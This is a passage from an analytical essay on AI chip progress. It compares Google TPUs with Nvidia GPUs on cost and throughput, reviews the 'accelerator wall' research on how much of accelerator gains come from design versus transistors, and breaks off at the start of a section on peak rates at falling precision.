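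Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, almost caught up with Nvidia's Blackwell in its specifications. Nvidia sells Blackwell as the B200, as the faster GB200, which comes with Nvidia's own CPU, and in upgraded versions called the B300 and GB300. The first outside measurements of Ironwood appeared in September 2026. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open-weight model, in 8-bit arithmetic on Ironwood, the B200 and the B300. Each query had about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and 1,000 of output.

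At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood processed 9,364 tokens per second per chip, 5% more than the B200's 8,903. At 100 tokens per second per user, Ironwood's cost per token was 19% lower than the B200's, but its hourly cost was about 30% lower, so it must have processed roughly 14% fewer tokens per chip. Nvidia's chips had higher throughput at most speeds.

The test also left out some of Blackwell's strengths. Blackwell has circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks, so Nvidia is still ahead when users accept the small loss of quality from 4-bit numbers. Ibarra and colleagues also compared Ironwood with a rack of 72 GB300s that used separate chips to process prompts and generate answers. At medium response times, the rack had about 30% better performance per dollar. Google uses the same technique internally, but its software for outside customers did not yet fully support it.

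MLPerf offers no direct comparison of Ironwood and Blackwell for inference. Kim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that Google entered Trillium in the round published in April 2025 but no TPU in the next one, and that Ironwood was missing from the 2026 round. The Decoder reports that software alone doubled Nvidia's throughput on the same hardware in that round, a much larger change than the gap between Ironwood and the B200. Training results also depend heavily on the number of chips. NVIDIA (2026) reported in June that it had trained Llama 3.1 405B to the required accuracy in about seven minutes, using 8,192 GB200s.

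The table's peak rates and memory bandwidths are the makers' specifications, including those reported in Briefly's *TPU v7, Google's answer to Nvidia's Blackwell is nearly here* and Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. The power figures are measurements from MLPerf training runs. Hourly costs are estimates of what a chip costs its owner to buy and run. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* puts Ironwood's cost to Google at $1.03 an hour. The costs of the B200 and of an Ironwood that another company buys follow from the ratios that Ibarra and colleagues report. The last column is the hourly cost divided by the peak 8-bit rate.

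| Chip | Peak rate (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power in use (W) | Cost per hour | Cost per 10¹⁸ peak operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 275 (16-bit) | 1.2 | 197–206 | – | – |
| A100 | 312 (16-bit) | 2.0 | 273–380 | – | – |
| Ironwood, Google's cost | 4,600 (8-bit) | 7.4 | – | $1.03 | 6.2 cents |
| Ironwood, buyer's cost | 4,600 (8-bit) | 7.4 | – | $1.21 | 7.3 cents |
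| B200 | 4,500 (8-bit) | 8.0 | – | $1.73 | 10.7 cents |
| GB200 | 5,000 (8-bit) | 8.0 | – | $1.84 | 10.2 cents |
| GB300 | 5,000 (8-bit) | 8.0 | – | $2.36 | 13.1 cents |
| TPU 8t | 12,600 (4-bit) | 6.5 | – | – | – |
| TPU 8i | 10,100 (4-bit) | 8.6 | – | – | – |
| Rubin | twice Blackwell's per tensor core | 22 | – | $3.57 | – |

### Rubin, the eighth TPU and Trainium

Rubin is Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) analyses early results from the cloud company CoreWeave, which ran the DeepSeek R1 model on a pre-production Rubin rack. CoreWeave reported ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200, but it used GB200 results from 2025. Compared with a GB300 running July 2026 software, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as many at 200. Rubin also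 costs nearly twice as much per hour as a GB200, so it reduced the cost per token by a factor of only 1.5 at up to 100 tokens per second, and 3 at 200 to 250.

Google's eighth-generation TPUs are the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. The 8t's peak rate is 2.7 times Ironwood's, but for numbers with half as many bits. Multiplying each rate by the number of bits, as Epoch AI does, gives a gain of 1.4 times. Some of that gain probably comes from better transistors, since heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) reports that the chips apparently use a 2 nm process. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports Google's claim that the 8t has about twice Ironwood's performance per watt.

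Using separate chips for training (the 8t) and inference (the 8i) is a further step in specialisation. Inference needs more memory bandwidth per operation, and the 8i has about 1.6 times as much per operation as the 8t, along with three times the on-chip memory. Google says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that it sized that memory to hold the stored context of reasoning models. StorageReview's *Google announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* reports Google's claim of 80% better performance per dollar than Ironwood for language-model inference. This figure includes the effects of the new process and 4-bit arithmetic, so the gain from splitting training and inference is probably smaller.

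Nvidia had added matrix units and support for 8-bit integers after Google did, and by this time Google was also adopting features that GPUs already had. Ironwood was the first TPU with circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers, and TPUs gained 4-bit circuits only after Blackwell had them. The two lines now use much the same ideas, which helps explain why neither stays far ahead.

Amazon's Trainium is another major line of custom chips. Patel and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 relied mostly on TPUs and Trainium for training and inference. In their Rubin analysis, Ibarra and colleagues write that messages between Blackwell chips take several times as long as those between TPUs or Trainium chips. Custom chips are clearly good enough for leading models, but buyers may choose them for their price or because GPUs are scarce, so their popularity is weak evidence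 of a gain from their design.

### Why a cheaper operation may not be a design gain

A chip can offer cheaper operations because it has a better design, it uses a newer process node, or its price includes less profit. Only the first of these counts as a design gain.

The move from 16 nm to 7 nm let Google fit twice as many matrix units on the TPU v4 as on the TPU v3. Forecasts usually have a separate term for better transistors, so adding this improvement to the design term would count it twice.

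Profit margins affect the price without changing the chip. Google pays a margin to Broadcom, which supplies its TPUs, but Patel and colleagues say it is much smaller than Nvidia's. Nvidia also earns its margin on the rest of the system, including CPUs, switches and cables. As a result, an hour of Ironwood costs Google about 44% less than an hour of a GB200. By the table's figures, Google gets 1.6 times as many peak operations per dollar from Ironwood as from a GB200, while a company that buys Ironwood gets 1.4 times as many, a difference due entirely to the price Google charges.

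A buyer can get lower prices without switching chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia hardware because it could credibly threaten to buy TPUs. A 30% discount raises the performance per dollar of the same hardware by a factor of 1.4.

The same reasoning applies to Ironwood's best result in the Qwen test, where a buyer got 50% more tokens per dollar than from a B200. Higher throughput contributed a factor of 1.05, which was multiplied by 1.43 from lower hourly cost. The throughput factor may include some transistor gain, and the cost factor may include some design gain, since a chip that does the same work with less silicon is cheaper to make. Separating design from profit would require manufacturing costs for both systems, without any seller's margin.

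Lower margins benefit buyers, so a forecast of price-performance can include them, but as a separate term with its own limit. If a seller keeps 70 cents of every dollar as profit, removing the whole margin would cut the price by a factor of 3.3, but this could happen only once.

### Counting the same gain twice

From the K80 to the GB200, the peak rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose about 1,800-fold, from 2.8 trillion 32-bit operations per second to 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Much of this increase came from the same kinds of design changes that Google made, so a trend line fitted to these GPUs already includes their effect. The Next Platform (2023) reported that Google attributed a 100-fold improvement in its own performance per dollar of ownership cost to changes that included matrix hardware, high-bandwidth memory, lower precision, fast links between chips and liquid cooling. Nvidia's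 Blackwell systems also have all of these features.

If the forecaster multiplies the trend by 15 because the first TPU was 15 times as fast as a K80, the forecast counts many of these improvements twice. For the Qwen test, this method would predict that a custom chip generates about 134,000 tokens per second, 15 times the B200's rate, but Ironwood generated 9,364.

A forecast that starts from the K80 but extrapolates only better transistors should add the gain from matrix units and shorter numbers once, because its trend leaves them out. A forecast that starts from Blackwell should add only what a custom chip gains over Blackwell, and only for the share of spending that moves to such chips. If a share *s* of spending moves from GPUs to chips with *L* times their price-performance, the average improves by a factor of:

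**1 + s × (L − 1)**

If half of spending moves to chips that are 1.5 times as good per dollar, average performance per dollar rises by a factor of 1.25. Even this gain may already be included in the price-performance trend. Epoch AI's data include TPUs at Google's cost, so purchases that moved from Nvidia to Google have already raised the average.

A future custom chip could open up another large lead, as the first TPU did, before GPUs copy it, but the GPU trend since 2015 already includes one such round of copying. To add another jump, a forecaster has to argue that design will improve faster than it did while GPUs were gaining matrix units and moving from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers. In 2023, The Next Platform predicted instead that changes to number formats and sparsity (skipping zeros) would soon stop providing further gains. If so, the GPU trend already includes gains that can't continue,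 and the forecaster should lower it.

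## The accelerator wall: dividing out the gains from better transistors

Comparing a TPU with a GPU made on the same process node leaves out the transistor gain, but it shows the effect of design at only one moment. Finding out whether design keeps improving requires comparing chips from many years and nodes and dividing out the gains from better transistors. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) did this for four kinds of work and found that transistors accounted for most of the improvement, and that design added little after each move to a new kind of chip. The "accelerator wall" is their name for the limit that specialised chips will reach once transistors stop improving.

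### What a chip's transistors should deliver

The method needs an estimate of how fast a chip ought to be, given only its physical properties. Fuchs and Wentzlaff built a model for this from the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. Its inputs are the process node, the die area, the clock frequency and the power limit. Makers of specialised chips don't always publish transistor counts, so the model estimates them with a fitted curve:

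**transistors ≈ 4.99 billion × (die area ÷ node²)^0.877**

The area is in square millimetres and the node in nanometres. Because the exponent is below one, a die twice as large has only about 84% more transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff explain that large chips are more complex and so harder to fill completely.

A chip may also not be able to use all its transistors at once, because they would produce too much heat. A second set of curves estimates how many can be active at a given power and clock speed. For nodes from 10 nm to 5 nm, the number of active transistors times the clock speed in gigahertz is about 2.15 billion × watts^0.402.

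Consider the case of an 800 mm² chip made at 5 nm and clocked at 1 GHz. Its area divided by the node squared is 32, which gives about 104 billion transistors. An 800-watt limit allows only about 32 billion of them, or 30%, to be active. Fuchs and Wentzlaff therefore estimate that the chip would have about 1,000 times the throughput of a small 45 nm chip if power were unlimited, but only about 300 times under the 800-watt limit.

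The model also allows for changes in the speed and energy use of individual transistors from node to node. Dividing the results for two chips gives the physical gain, and the chip specialisation return (CSR) is what remains of the total:

**CSR = total gain ÷ physical gain**

CSR measures design gain. A CSR of 1 means that a new chip has improved on an old one exactly as much as expected from its transistors alone. The improvement can be in speed, speed per square millimetre or work per joule.

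Fuchs and Wentzlaff did not calculate a CSR for the first TPU, but their curves can be used to estimate one. The TPU and the K80 GPU were both 28 nm chips. The TPU's smaller die should have about 63% as many transistors as a K80 die, and its clock was 1.25 times as fast, so their model predicts 0.79 times the K80's throughput. Google measured a ratio of 13.2 to 15.3. Dividing by 0.79 gives a CSR of about 17 to 19, far above anything Fuchs and Wentzlaff found among successive chips of the same kind.

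### Bitcoin, video, graphics and neural networks

Bitcoin mining is the simplest case. Miners run a fixed function, SHA-256, on one input after another until an input gives a suitable result. They began to use custom chips for this around 2012, and within about four years the number of SHA-256 calculations per second per square millimetre had risen 510-fold. Over the same period the chips moved from a 130 nm process to 16 nm, and the model attributes a factor of 307 to better transistors:

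**510 ÷ 307 ≈ 1.7**

So design made the chips only 1.7 times better in those years, and added nothing in the last two. For energy efficiency, CSR even fell for a time. Electricity had become the miners' main cost, so they moved from 110 nm to 28 nm chips in only 15 months. The new chips used much less energy, but still more than their transistors should have needed, because designers had no time to refine them.

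Video decoders show even less design gain. Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared 12 custom chips that research groups described between 2006 and 2017, made on nodes from 180 nm to 28 nm. The fastest had 64 times the throughput of the slowest, and the most efficient decoded 34 times as many pixels per joule. For the best performers, CSR was below 1. One of the newest chips had about 36 times as many transistors as the baseline, and that extra hardware explains its speed better than any improvement in the design.

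Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared GPUs using frame rates from 24 video games. Between the 65 nm and 16 nm nodes, frame rates and frames per joule rose 13- to 16-fold, while CSR was only 1.0 to 1.6. Newer architectures beat older ones on the same node, but the first architecture on each new node tended to have a lower CSR than its predecessor, which undid some of the progress. Nvidia's 16 nm Pascal GPUs had about the same CSR as its 65 nm Tesla GPUs.

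Keeping CSR flat still takes design work. Fuchs and Wentzlaff point out that a chip with ten times as many circuits needs new architecture and software to keep them all in use, and that without this work CSR would fall. A forecast that extrapolates transistor gains in full therefore already assumes a good deal of successful design.

The neural-network case covers field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), the rewirable chips that Microsoft used in Catapult. Researchers had published many FPGA designs for two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16, all on 28 nm or 20 nm chips. On AlexNet, the best design was about 24 times as fast as the slowest and 14 times as energy-efficient. On VGG-16, a much larger network, it was about 9 times as fast and 7 times as energy-efficient. CSR rose as high as 6, well above its level for successive chips in the other three cases. Part of the rise in CSR came from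 better algorithms, such as the Winograd transform, which calculates small convolutions with fewer multiplications.

However, the fastest FPGA designs did not have the best CSR. They were fast mainly because they used more of the chip's circuits, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff count as a larger physical budget. That is debatable, because arranging a network to fill more of an FPGA is a large part of the designer's job, so CSR probably understates the design gain here. Ranking chips by total performance has a similar effect in all four cases, since the chips with the most transistors tend to rank highest, even if other chips use their transistors better.

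### One jump for each new kind of chip

Before custom chips, Bitcoin miners used CPUs, then GPUs, then FPGAs. Per square millimetre, the best custom chip performed about 600,000 times as well as the AMD CPU that Fuchs and Wentzlaff used as a baseline, but only about 600 times as well as the weakest custom chip. Moving from that CPU to even the weakest custom chip therefore improved performance per square millimetre about 1,000-fold. After that, design contributed a factor of about two over several generations. One of the few later improvements, a rearrangement of the algorithm called ASICBoost, raised performance by 20%, a gain that could be made only once.

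The same thing has since happened to FPGAs running neural networks. AMD's Versal chips combine rewirable logic with AI Engines, which are small fixed processors for multiplying and adding short numbers. *DPUV4E* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares several designs running the image classifier ResNet-50. The table adds images per joule, calculated from the average power reported in the paper.

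| Design | Images per second | Average power (W) | Images per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's design for an ordinary FPGA | 169 | 16.3 | 10 |
| Earlier design with AI Engines | 4,050 | 62.8 | 64 |
| Li and colleagues' design on the same Versal chip | 6,257 | 88.3 | 71 |

Changing the chip raised speed 24-fold and images per joule 6-fold. Some of that gain came from the new chip being bigger, and some probably came from better transistors. The next design for the same chip was 1.5 times as fast, partly because of a higher clock speed, but processed only 10% more images per joule.

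Intel made a similar change when it built fixed blocks for matrix arithmetic into the Stratix 10 NX, an FPGA. The dissertation *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning* (2026) reports that a design using these blocks ran convolutional networks four times as fast as earlier FPGA accelerators.

The history of TPUs and GPUs also fits this pattern. Moving to matrix units and lower-precision numbers brought one large gain, first for Google and soon after for Nvidia. A forecaster who expects another gain that large has to name the next kind of chip that would bring it, because better versions of the current kind have not been enough in any of these cases.

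### Why there should be a wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff also give a theoretical reason to expect a limit. If the calculation and the number of transistors are both fixed, there are only finitely many ways to arrange the calculation on the transistors. One arrangement must therefore be the best, and no designer can improve on it. Each improvement towards it leaves less room for further gains. In a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Fuchs and Wentzlaff describe optimization gains as "non-recurring".

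They divide specialisation into three techniques, each of which designers can apply to a chip's memory, communication or computation, and use the first TPU as their example:

- **Simplification** removes whatever the calculation doesn't need. The TPU multiplied 8-bit integers, used plain DDR3 memory for its weights and moved data through simple queues.
- **Partitioning** splits the work among circuits that run side by side, such as the TPU's thousands of multiply-accumulate circuits.
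- **Heterogeneity** gives particular steps their own hardware. The TPU had a separate circuit for the simple function at the end of each layer, and it kept inputs and intermediate results in a different memory from the weights.

To find the limits of these techniques, Fuchs and Wentzlaff draw a calculation as a graph, in which each point is a value or an operation and each arrow shows where a result goes next. For example, an artificial neuron with 256 inputs can do all 256 multiplications at once, but it then has to add the products. Adding them in pairs leaves 128 sums, then 64, and so on, reaching a single total after eight rounds. The neuron needs nine successive steps, however many circuits the chip has, and it can never use more than 256 multipliers. A whole layer has far more work that can be done in parallel, but the same two limits apply. Partitioning can't make a calculation shorter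 than its longest chain of dependent steps, and it can't use more circuits than there are values to calculate at one time.

Simplification reaches its limit when only a few logic gates remain, which process the numbers one bit at a time. This saves much of the chip's area but is very slow. Heterogeneity taken to its extreme would replace the calculation with a table of all possible answers. For one multiplication of two 8-bit numbers, the table needs 65,536 entries, which is feasible. For a neuron with 256 inputs of 8 bits each, it would need 2²⁰⁴⁸ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

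The argument correctly shows that a best design exists, but not how far today's chips are from it. Fuchs and Wentzlaff concede in their blog post that the space of possible designs is "potentially large". The argument also assumes that the calculation stays the same. If researchers find an algorithm that needs half as many multiplications, the graph changes and so does the best possible chip. CSR counts such an algorithm as a design gain, so the finite number of arrangements for any one graph does not by itself limit CSR.

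The evidence for a nearby limit therefore has to come from the record of actual chips. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that CSR stalled when the calculation was simple and fixed, as in Bitcoin mining; when the gains came from adding more parallel circuits, as in graphics; or when engineers had studied the problem for decades, as with video decoding. They note that these conditions also make a task attractive for an accelerator. Neural networks met only some of them in 2019. They consist mostly of multiplications that can run in parallel, but designers were still changing both the networks and the number formats used to represent them.

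### Who gets the credit for parallelism

Fuchs and Wentzlaff also simulated accelerators for 16 tasks, including matrix multiplication. They varied the process node from 45 nm to 5 nm, the degree of simplification, and the number of parallel parts from 1 to 524,288. Partitioning produced most of the gain in speed, while better transistors produced most of the gain in energy efficiency. Because a chip with more parallel parts needs more transistors, they counted partitioning as dependent on transistors and therefore concluded that CSR was low.

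*Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) also attributes most of an accelerator's speedup to parallelism, but adds that specialisation makes the parallelism possible. For example, the first TPU had far more multiply-accumulate circuits than a K80 die because each circuit was smaller, not because the TPU's transistors were better.

Both accounts can be right about different chips. A company can fit twice as many circuits on a chip by moving to a newer node, which is a transistor gain, or by staying on the old node and shrinking each circuit with shorter numbers, which is a design gain. The simulation counts all parallelism as a transistor gain, so its low CSR is weak evidence about a change like the one from the K80 to the TPU. The comparisons of real chips are better evidence because they account for chip size.

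### The projections for 5 nm

In 2019, the industry's roadmap listed 5 nm as the last node at which transistors would improve. Fuchs and Wentzlaff used this to estimate where the wall would be. For each kind of work, they took the best chips at every level of physical capability, fitted curves through them and extended the curves to a 5 nm chip. A straight line gave the optimistic estimate, and a logarithmic curve, on which each doubling of physical capability adds the same amount, gave the pessimistic one.

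| Kind of work | Gain in speed so far | CSR for successive chips | Further gain in speed by 5 nm | Further gain in energy efficiency by 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, custom chips | 510–600× | 1.7–2 | 2–20× | 1.4–5× |
| Video decoding, custom chips | 64× | below 1 for the best | 3–130× | 1.2–14× |
| Graphics, GPUs | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6 | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Neural networks, FPGAs | up to 24× | up to 6 | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |

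"The Accelerator Wall" includes the benefit of moving to 5 nm transistors in its projected gains. For neural networks, it projects a total remaining speedup of 2.1 to 3.4 times from transistors and design together. A forecaster who multiplies a transistor trend by 3.4 to allow for better design would therefore count the transistor gains twice.

The ranges also differ greatly in width. For video decoding, the optimistic estimate is more than 40 times the pessimistic one, which makes that projection almost impossible to refute. The neural-network range is narrow, but it rests on only four years of data, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff warned made the field harder to predict than graphics.

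### What happened afterwards

The projection for Bitcoin held up well. It gave a limit of 24.4 to 82.1 billion SHA-256 calculations per joule at 5 nm. In the industry's usual unit, joules per trillion calculations, that is 41 to 12.2, where lower is better. According to D-Central, which sells mining equipment, miners with 5 nm chips use about 21 to 15 joules, which is within the range. Miners with 3 nm chips use about 10, which is beyond it, and Glassnode's *BTC ASIC Fleet Power Consumption* lists a machine from January 2026 at 9.5. These figures are for complete mining machines, while the projection was for chips, so the chips themselves do somewhat better. Still, miners got clearly past the projected limit only with a newer node, as the theory would suggest for a calculation that never changes.

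The neural-network projection failed badly. It gave a limit of 3,000 to 4,600 billion operations per second for a 5 nm FPGA. ResNet-50 takes 8.19 billion operations per image, so the design by Li and colleagues delivers

**6,257 images per second × 8.19 billion operations ≈ 51,000 billion operations per second**

This is 11 to 17 times the projected limit. The chip's energy efficiency, about 580 billion operations per joule, is 5 to 7 times the projected limit of 85.5 to 111.6 billion. The chip is rated at 125 watts, below the 150 watts the projection allowed, so higher power use does not explain the difference.

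The comparison is imperfect because the projection came from AlexNet and VGG-16 rather than ResNet-50, and the newer design uses 8-bit integers throughout. But the AI Engines clearly explain much of the difference. They run at 1.6 GHz, while the projection assumed 400 MHz, a typical speed for rewirable logic. In effect, AMD built a different kind of chip from the one in the projection and sold it to the same customers.

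Even without such a change, the estimate was too low. Li and colleagues also list an Intel Stratix 10 design that uses only ordinary FPGA logic with fast memory. It delivers 7,730 billion operations per second, or 1.7 to 2.6 times the projected limit. So design and transistors improved more than the 2019 curves allowed for, though the error would have been tolerable for a long-range forecast if the type of chip had stayed the same.

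### Which assumptions failed

The most obvious mistake was to treat 5 nm as the end of transistor shrinking. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, began mass production at 2 nm in the last quarter of 2025 (TechNode, *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges*, 2026). It plans to start production on its A14 process in 2028 and on A13 and A12 in 2029 (TSMC, 2026). The names stand for 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 nm.

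But the steps have become small and slow. According to a SemiWiki news report, TSMC designed its 2 nm process to be 10% to 15% faster than its improved 3 nm process at the same power, and to fit 15% more transistors in the same area for a typical mix of circuits. TSMC says the same design will take up 6% less area on A13 than on A14. These gains are far smaller than the doublings of Moore's law. Delays are also common. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that another process, A16, has slipped to 2027. In TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says it now takes at least five years to develop a node like A14 and bring it to high-volume production. Fuchs and Wentzlaff were wrong about when transistors would stop improving, but right that designers could rely on them less and less.

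Manufacturers have partly made up for this by putting more silicon into each package. TSMC measures package size in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area its machines can print at once. It now makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans one of 14 reticles for 2028, with room for about ten large computing dies and 20 stacks of memory. The 2019 projections assumed a single die, so they missed this growth. The growth matters less for forecasts of price-performance, because buyers pay for the extra dies.

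The assumption of a constant workload proved the least accurate. Since 2019, AI companies have moved from image classifiers to large language models, and from 32-bit and 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones. Each change gave designers something new to optimise, such as the size of the TPU's grids. Bitcoin's SHA-256 function is fixed, so it gives designers no such opportunities. This difference probably explains why the projection for Bitcoin chips worked and the one for neural networks did not. It also means that the wall for neural networks will move for as long as the networks and their number formats keep changing, though it could become as firm as Bitcoin's if they stabilise.

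Two of the study's main findings still hold. Large gains from better design come with new kinds of chip and do not repeat in the next generation. Doing more work in parallel takes more silicon, so once designers have shrunk their circuits as far as they can, more speed requires better transistors or more of them.

### Area bloating and the next eight nodes

Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) revisit the problem in *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, modelling transistors, accelerators and whole chips for the eight nodes after 5 nm, from 3 nm down to A1.8 (nominally 0.18 nm). They ask how large a chip would have to be to keep delivering performance gains like those of the past, rather than projecting how fast chips will be.

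Chip area would have to grow at least 78-fold and manufacturing cost 117-fold. If that growth were spread evenly over eight steps, each new node would need a chip about 1.7 times as large and 1.8 times as expensive as the last. Yu and Wentzlaff call this area bloating. By comparison, the largest product on TSMC's roadmap, a 40-reticle system due in 2029, is only about seven times as large as the packages TSMC makes now.

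These numbers matter most for cost. Suppose, for illustration, that performance had doubled at every past node. After eight doublings, a chip would be 256 times as fast, but if it also cost 117 times as much to make, performance per dollar would rise only 2.2-fold, or about 10% per node. Forecasters who extrapolate chip performance and assume constant prices would miss nearly all of this increase in cost.

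Yu and Wentzlaff are more optimistic about heat than the 2019 study. In the earlier model, 70% of a large 5 nm chip had to stay inactive under an 800-watt limit. Stacking dies multiplies the heat produced per square millimetre, but Yu and Wentzlaff find that, with a limited number of layers, this heat levels off at later nodes, and liquid cooling can keep all of the silicon in use. The main constraint then becomes how much silicon a buyer can afford.

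Yu and Wentzlaff suggest, among other remedies, making accelerators less specialised. A chip with a separate circuit for every task needs a lot of area, and many of the circuits sit idle at any given time. They propose reconfigurable circuits that can each handle several related tasks, which would save significant area on chips that combine many accelerators. They also expect companies to keep chips in service for longer as new nodes arrive more slowly, so designers will have to allow for workloads that don't exist yet. A chip that already spends most of its area on matrix multiplication has less idle circuitry to save. But the proposal weakens the idea that designers can make up for slower transistor progress simply by specialising further, since beyond some point each additional special-purpose circuit takes up silicon that would be better used for a more general one.

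## Two accounts that give design more of the credit

The GPUs in Fuchs and Wentzlaff's study end with Nvidia's Pascal generation of 2016, the last one before Nvidia added matrix units. Two later accounts include the chips that followed, and both give better transistors much less credit. Nvidia attributes only a factor of 2.5 of the thousandfold rise in its chips' speed to better transistors. *Defying Moore* calculates that a move from 12 nm to 3 nm would make language models run only about 2.9 times as fast. A forecaster who divides these numbers out of the total and credits the rest to design will overestimate what designers achieved, even though both numbers are correct for what they measure.

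### Nvidia's thousandfold rise

In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a talk at the Hot Chips conference, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, compared the peak inference rates of the company's chips over ten years. The K20X of 2012 could do 3.94 trillion operations per second and the H100 could do 4,000 trillion. Dally split the rise into four factors:

**16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000**

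The K20X worked with 32-bit numbers, and the H100 can work with 8-bit ones. A complex instruction multiplies two small matrices instead of two numbers, so the chip fetches and decodes far fewer instructions for the same arithmetic. Sparsity means skipping half the multiplications when at least two of every four weights are zero. Process refers to the move from 28 nm to 5 nm manufacturing.

Dally (2023), in *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design*, described the result as inference performance that doubles every year. Merritt (2023), in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article for Nvidia, calls this trend Huang's law, after the company's chief executive. But the chart behind it is a series of separate steps, which include three one-off gains. The peak rate rose sixfold in 2017, when matrix units arrived, and doubled with the next chip, which brought 8-bit matrix arithmetic. Sparsity accounts for a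 factor of two in the step after that.

### How much of it came from transistors

The two chips differ in much more than design. The table's K20X figures come from NVIDIA's *Tesla K20X GPU Accelerator*, TechPowerUp and Techgage. Its H100 figures come from the launch specifications in NVIDIA (2022), except for the power limit, which comes from Dally, and the clock speed, which is calculated from the chip's 32-bit rate and its 16,896 ordinary arithmetic circuits.

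| | K20X | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 7.1 billion | 80 billion | 11.3 |
| Die area (mm²) | 561 | 814 | 1.5 |
| Transistors per mm² | 12.6 million | 98 million | 7.8 |
| Clock speed (GHz) | 0.73 | 1.78 | 2.4 |
| Power limit (W) | 235 | 700 | 3.0 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 0.25 | 3 | 12 |
| 32-bit peak without matrix units (trillion operations/s) | 3.94 | 60 | 15 |
| Highest advertised peak (trillion operations/s) | 3.94 | 4,000 | 1,015 |

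The 32-bit row is the simplest test of Nvidia's split, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic uses no matrix units, short numbers or sparsity. It still became 15 times as fast. If process contributed only a factor of 2.5, something other than the remaining three items on Dally's list must have contributed a factor of six. The H100 has 6.3 times as many 32-bit circuits as the K20X and runs them 2.4 times as fast. Dividing the full 1,015-fold gain by 15 leaves a factor of about 67 for matrix units, shorter numbers and sparsity together.

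Nvidia's factor for process is so low because Dally measures process by energy efficiency, as the 2026 version of the talk makes explicit. That is a reasonable choice for a chip limited by heat. But the H100 can also draw three times as much power as the K20X, and none of the four factors includes this increase. Performance rose a thousandfold, but performance per watt rose only about 340-fold. If process made each operation 2.5 times as efficient, the design changes account for a factor of about 136, and the extra power accounts for the remaining factor of 3.

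The matrix units also depend on having more transistors. At its peak without sparsity, the H100 completes about 563,000 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, compared with 2,688 for the K20X. Complex instructions keep that many circuits supplied with work, but building the circuits takes transistors, and the H100 has 11.3 times as many as the K20X. At the K20X's density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would cover about 6,300 mm², nearly eight times the H100's actual area and more than Nvidia could have fitted on a chip at 28 nm.

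The share of the gain attributed to transistors therefore depends on whether this extra silicon counts. A thousandfold rise is ten doublings, and the last column shows how many of those ten come from physical resources under each method.

| What counts as a physical gain | Physical gain | Left for design | Physical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of the process (Nvidia's method) | 2.5 | 406 | 13% |
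| Energy efficiency and the higher power limit | 7.4 | 136 | 29% |
| Number of transistors | 11.3 | 90 | 35% |
| Number of transistors and clock speed | 27 | 37 | 48% |

Counting the extra transistors raises the physical share from 13% to between 35% and 48%. Some of this comes from the die being 1.5 times as large, rather than from the process. But a larger die is not a design gain either, and the buyer has to pay for it.

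The last row may give design too little credit, since designers help to raise clock speeds and have to find work for every added circuit. But the first row can't be measuring design alone, because that would mean Nvidia could have made a 28 nm chip about 400 times as fast as the K20X by changing only the design. The first TPU, also a 28 nm chip, had only 23 times the K20X's peak rate. Enlarging it to the K20X's die area would raise this to about 40 times, and scaling it up to the K20X's power limit instead would give about 73 times. Sparsity could at most have doubled these figures. The evidence therefore suggests that the gain in peak rate from design is still very large, somewhere between 40 and 140 times.

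The best evidence for Dally's side is the step from the P100 to the V100, when Nvidia introduced matrix units. According to NVIDIA (2017), both chips have a 300-watt limit. The V100 has 38% more transistors and a 3% faster clock, but its 16-bit peak is six times as high. Transistors and clock speed account for a factor of 1.4, which leaves a design gain of about 4 in a single generation. In Nvidia's measurements, the V100 multiplied large matrices with 16-bit inputs more than nine times as fast as the P100 did with 32-bit inputs, which is not far below the twelvefold ratio of the corresponding peaks.

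The gains from design and manufacturing are harder to separate in the next large step, from the A100 to the H100. Nvidia attributes the H100's sixfold lead to 22% more processor blocks, matrix units that are twice as fast, 8-bit numbers, which double the speed again, and a clock that is 1.3 times as fast. The company credits its newer manufacturing process with the extra blocks and the faster clock, which together give a 1.6-fold gain. The faster matrix units could be credited to either design or manufacturing, because Nvidia redesigned them but also had 48% more transistors and a power limit of 700 watts instead of 400.

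### Peak rates at falling precision

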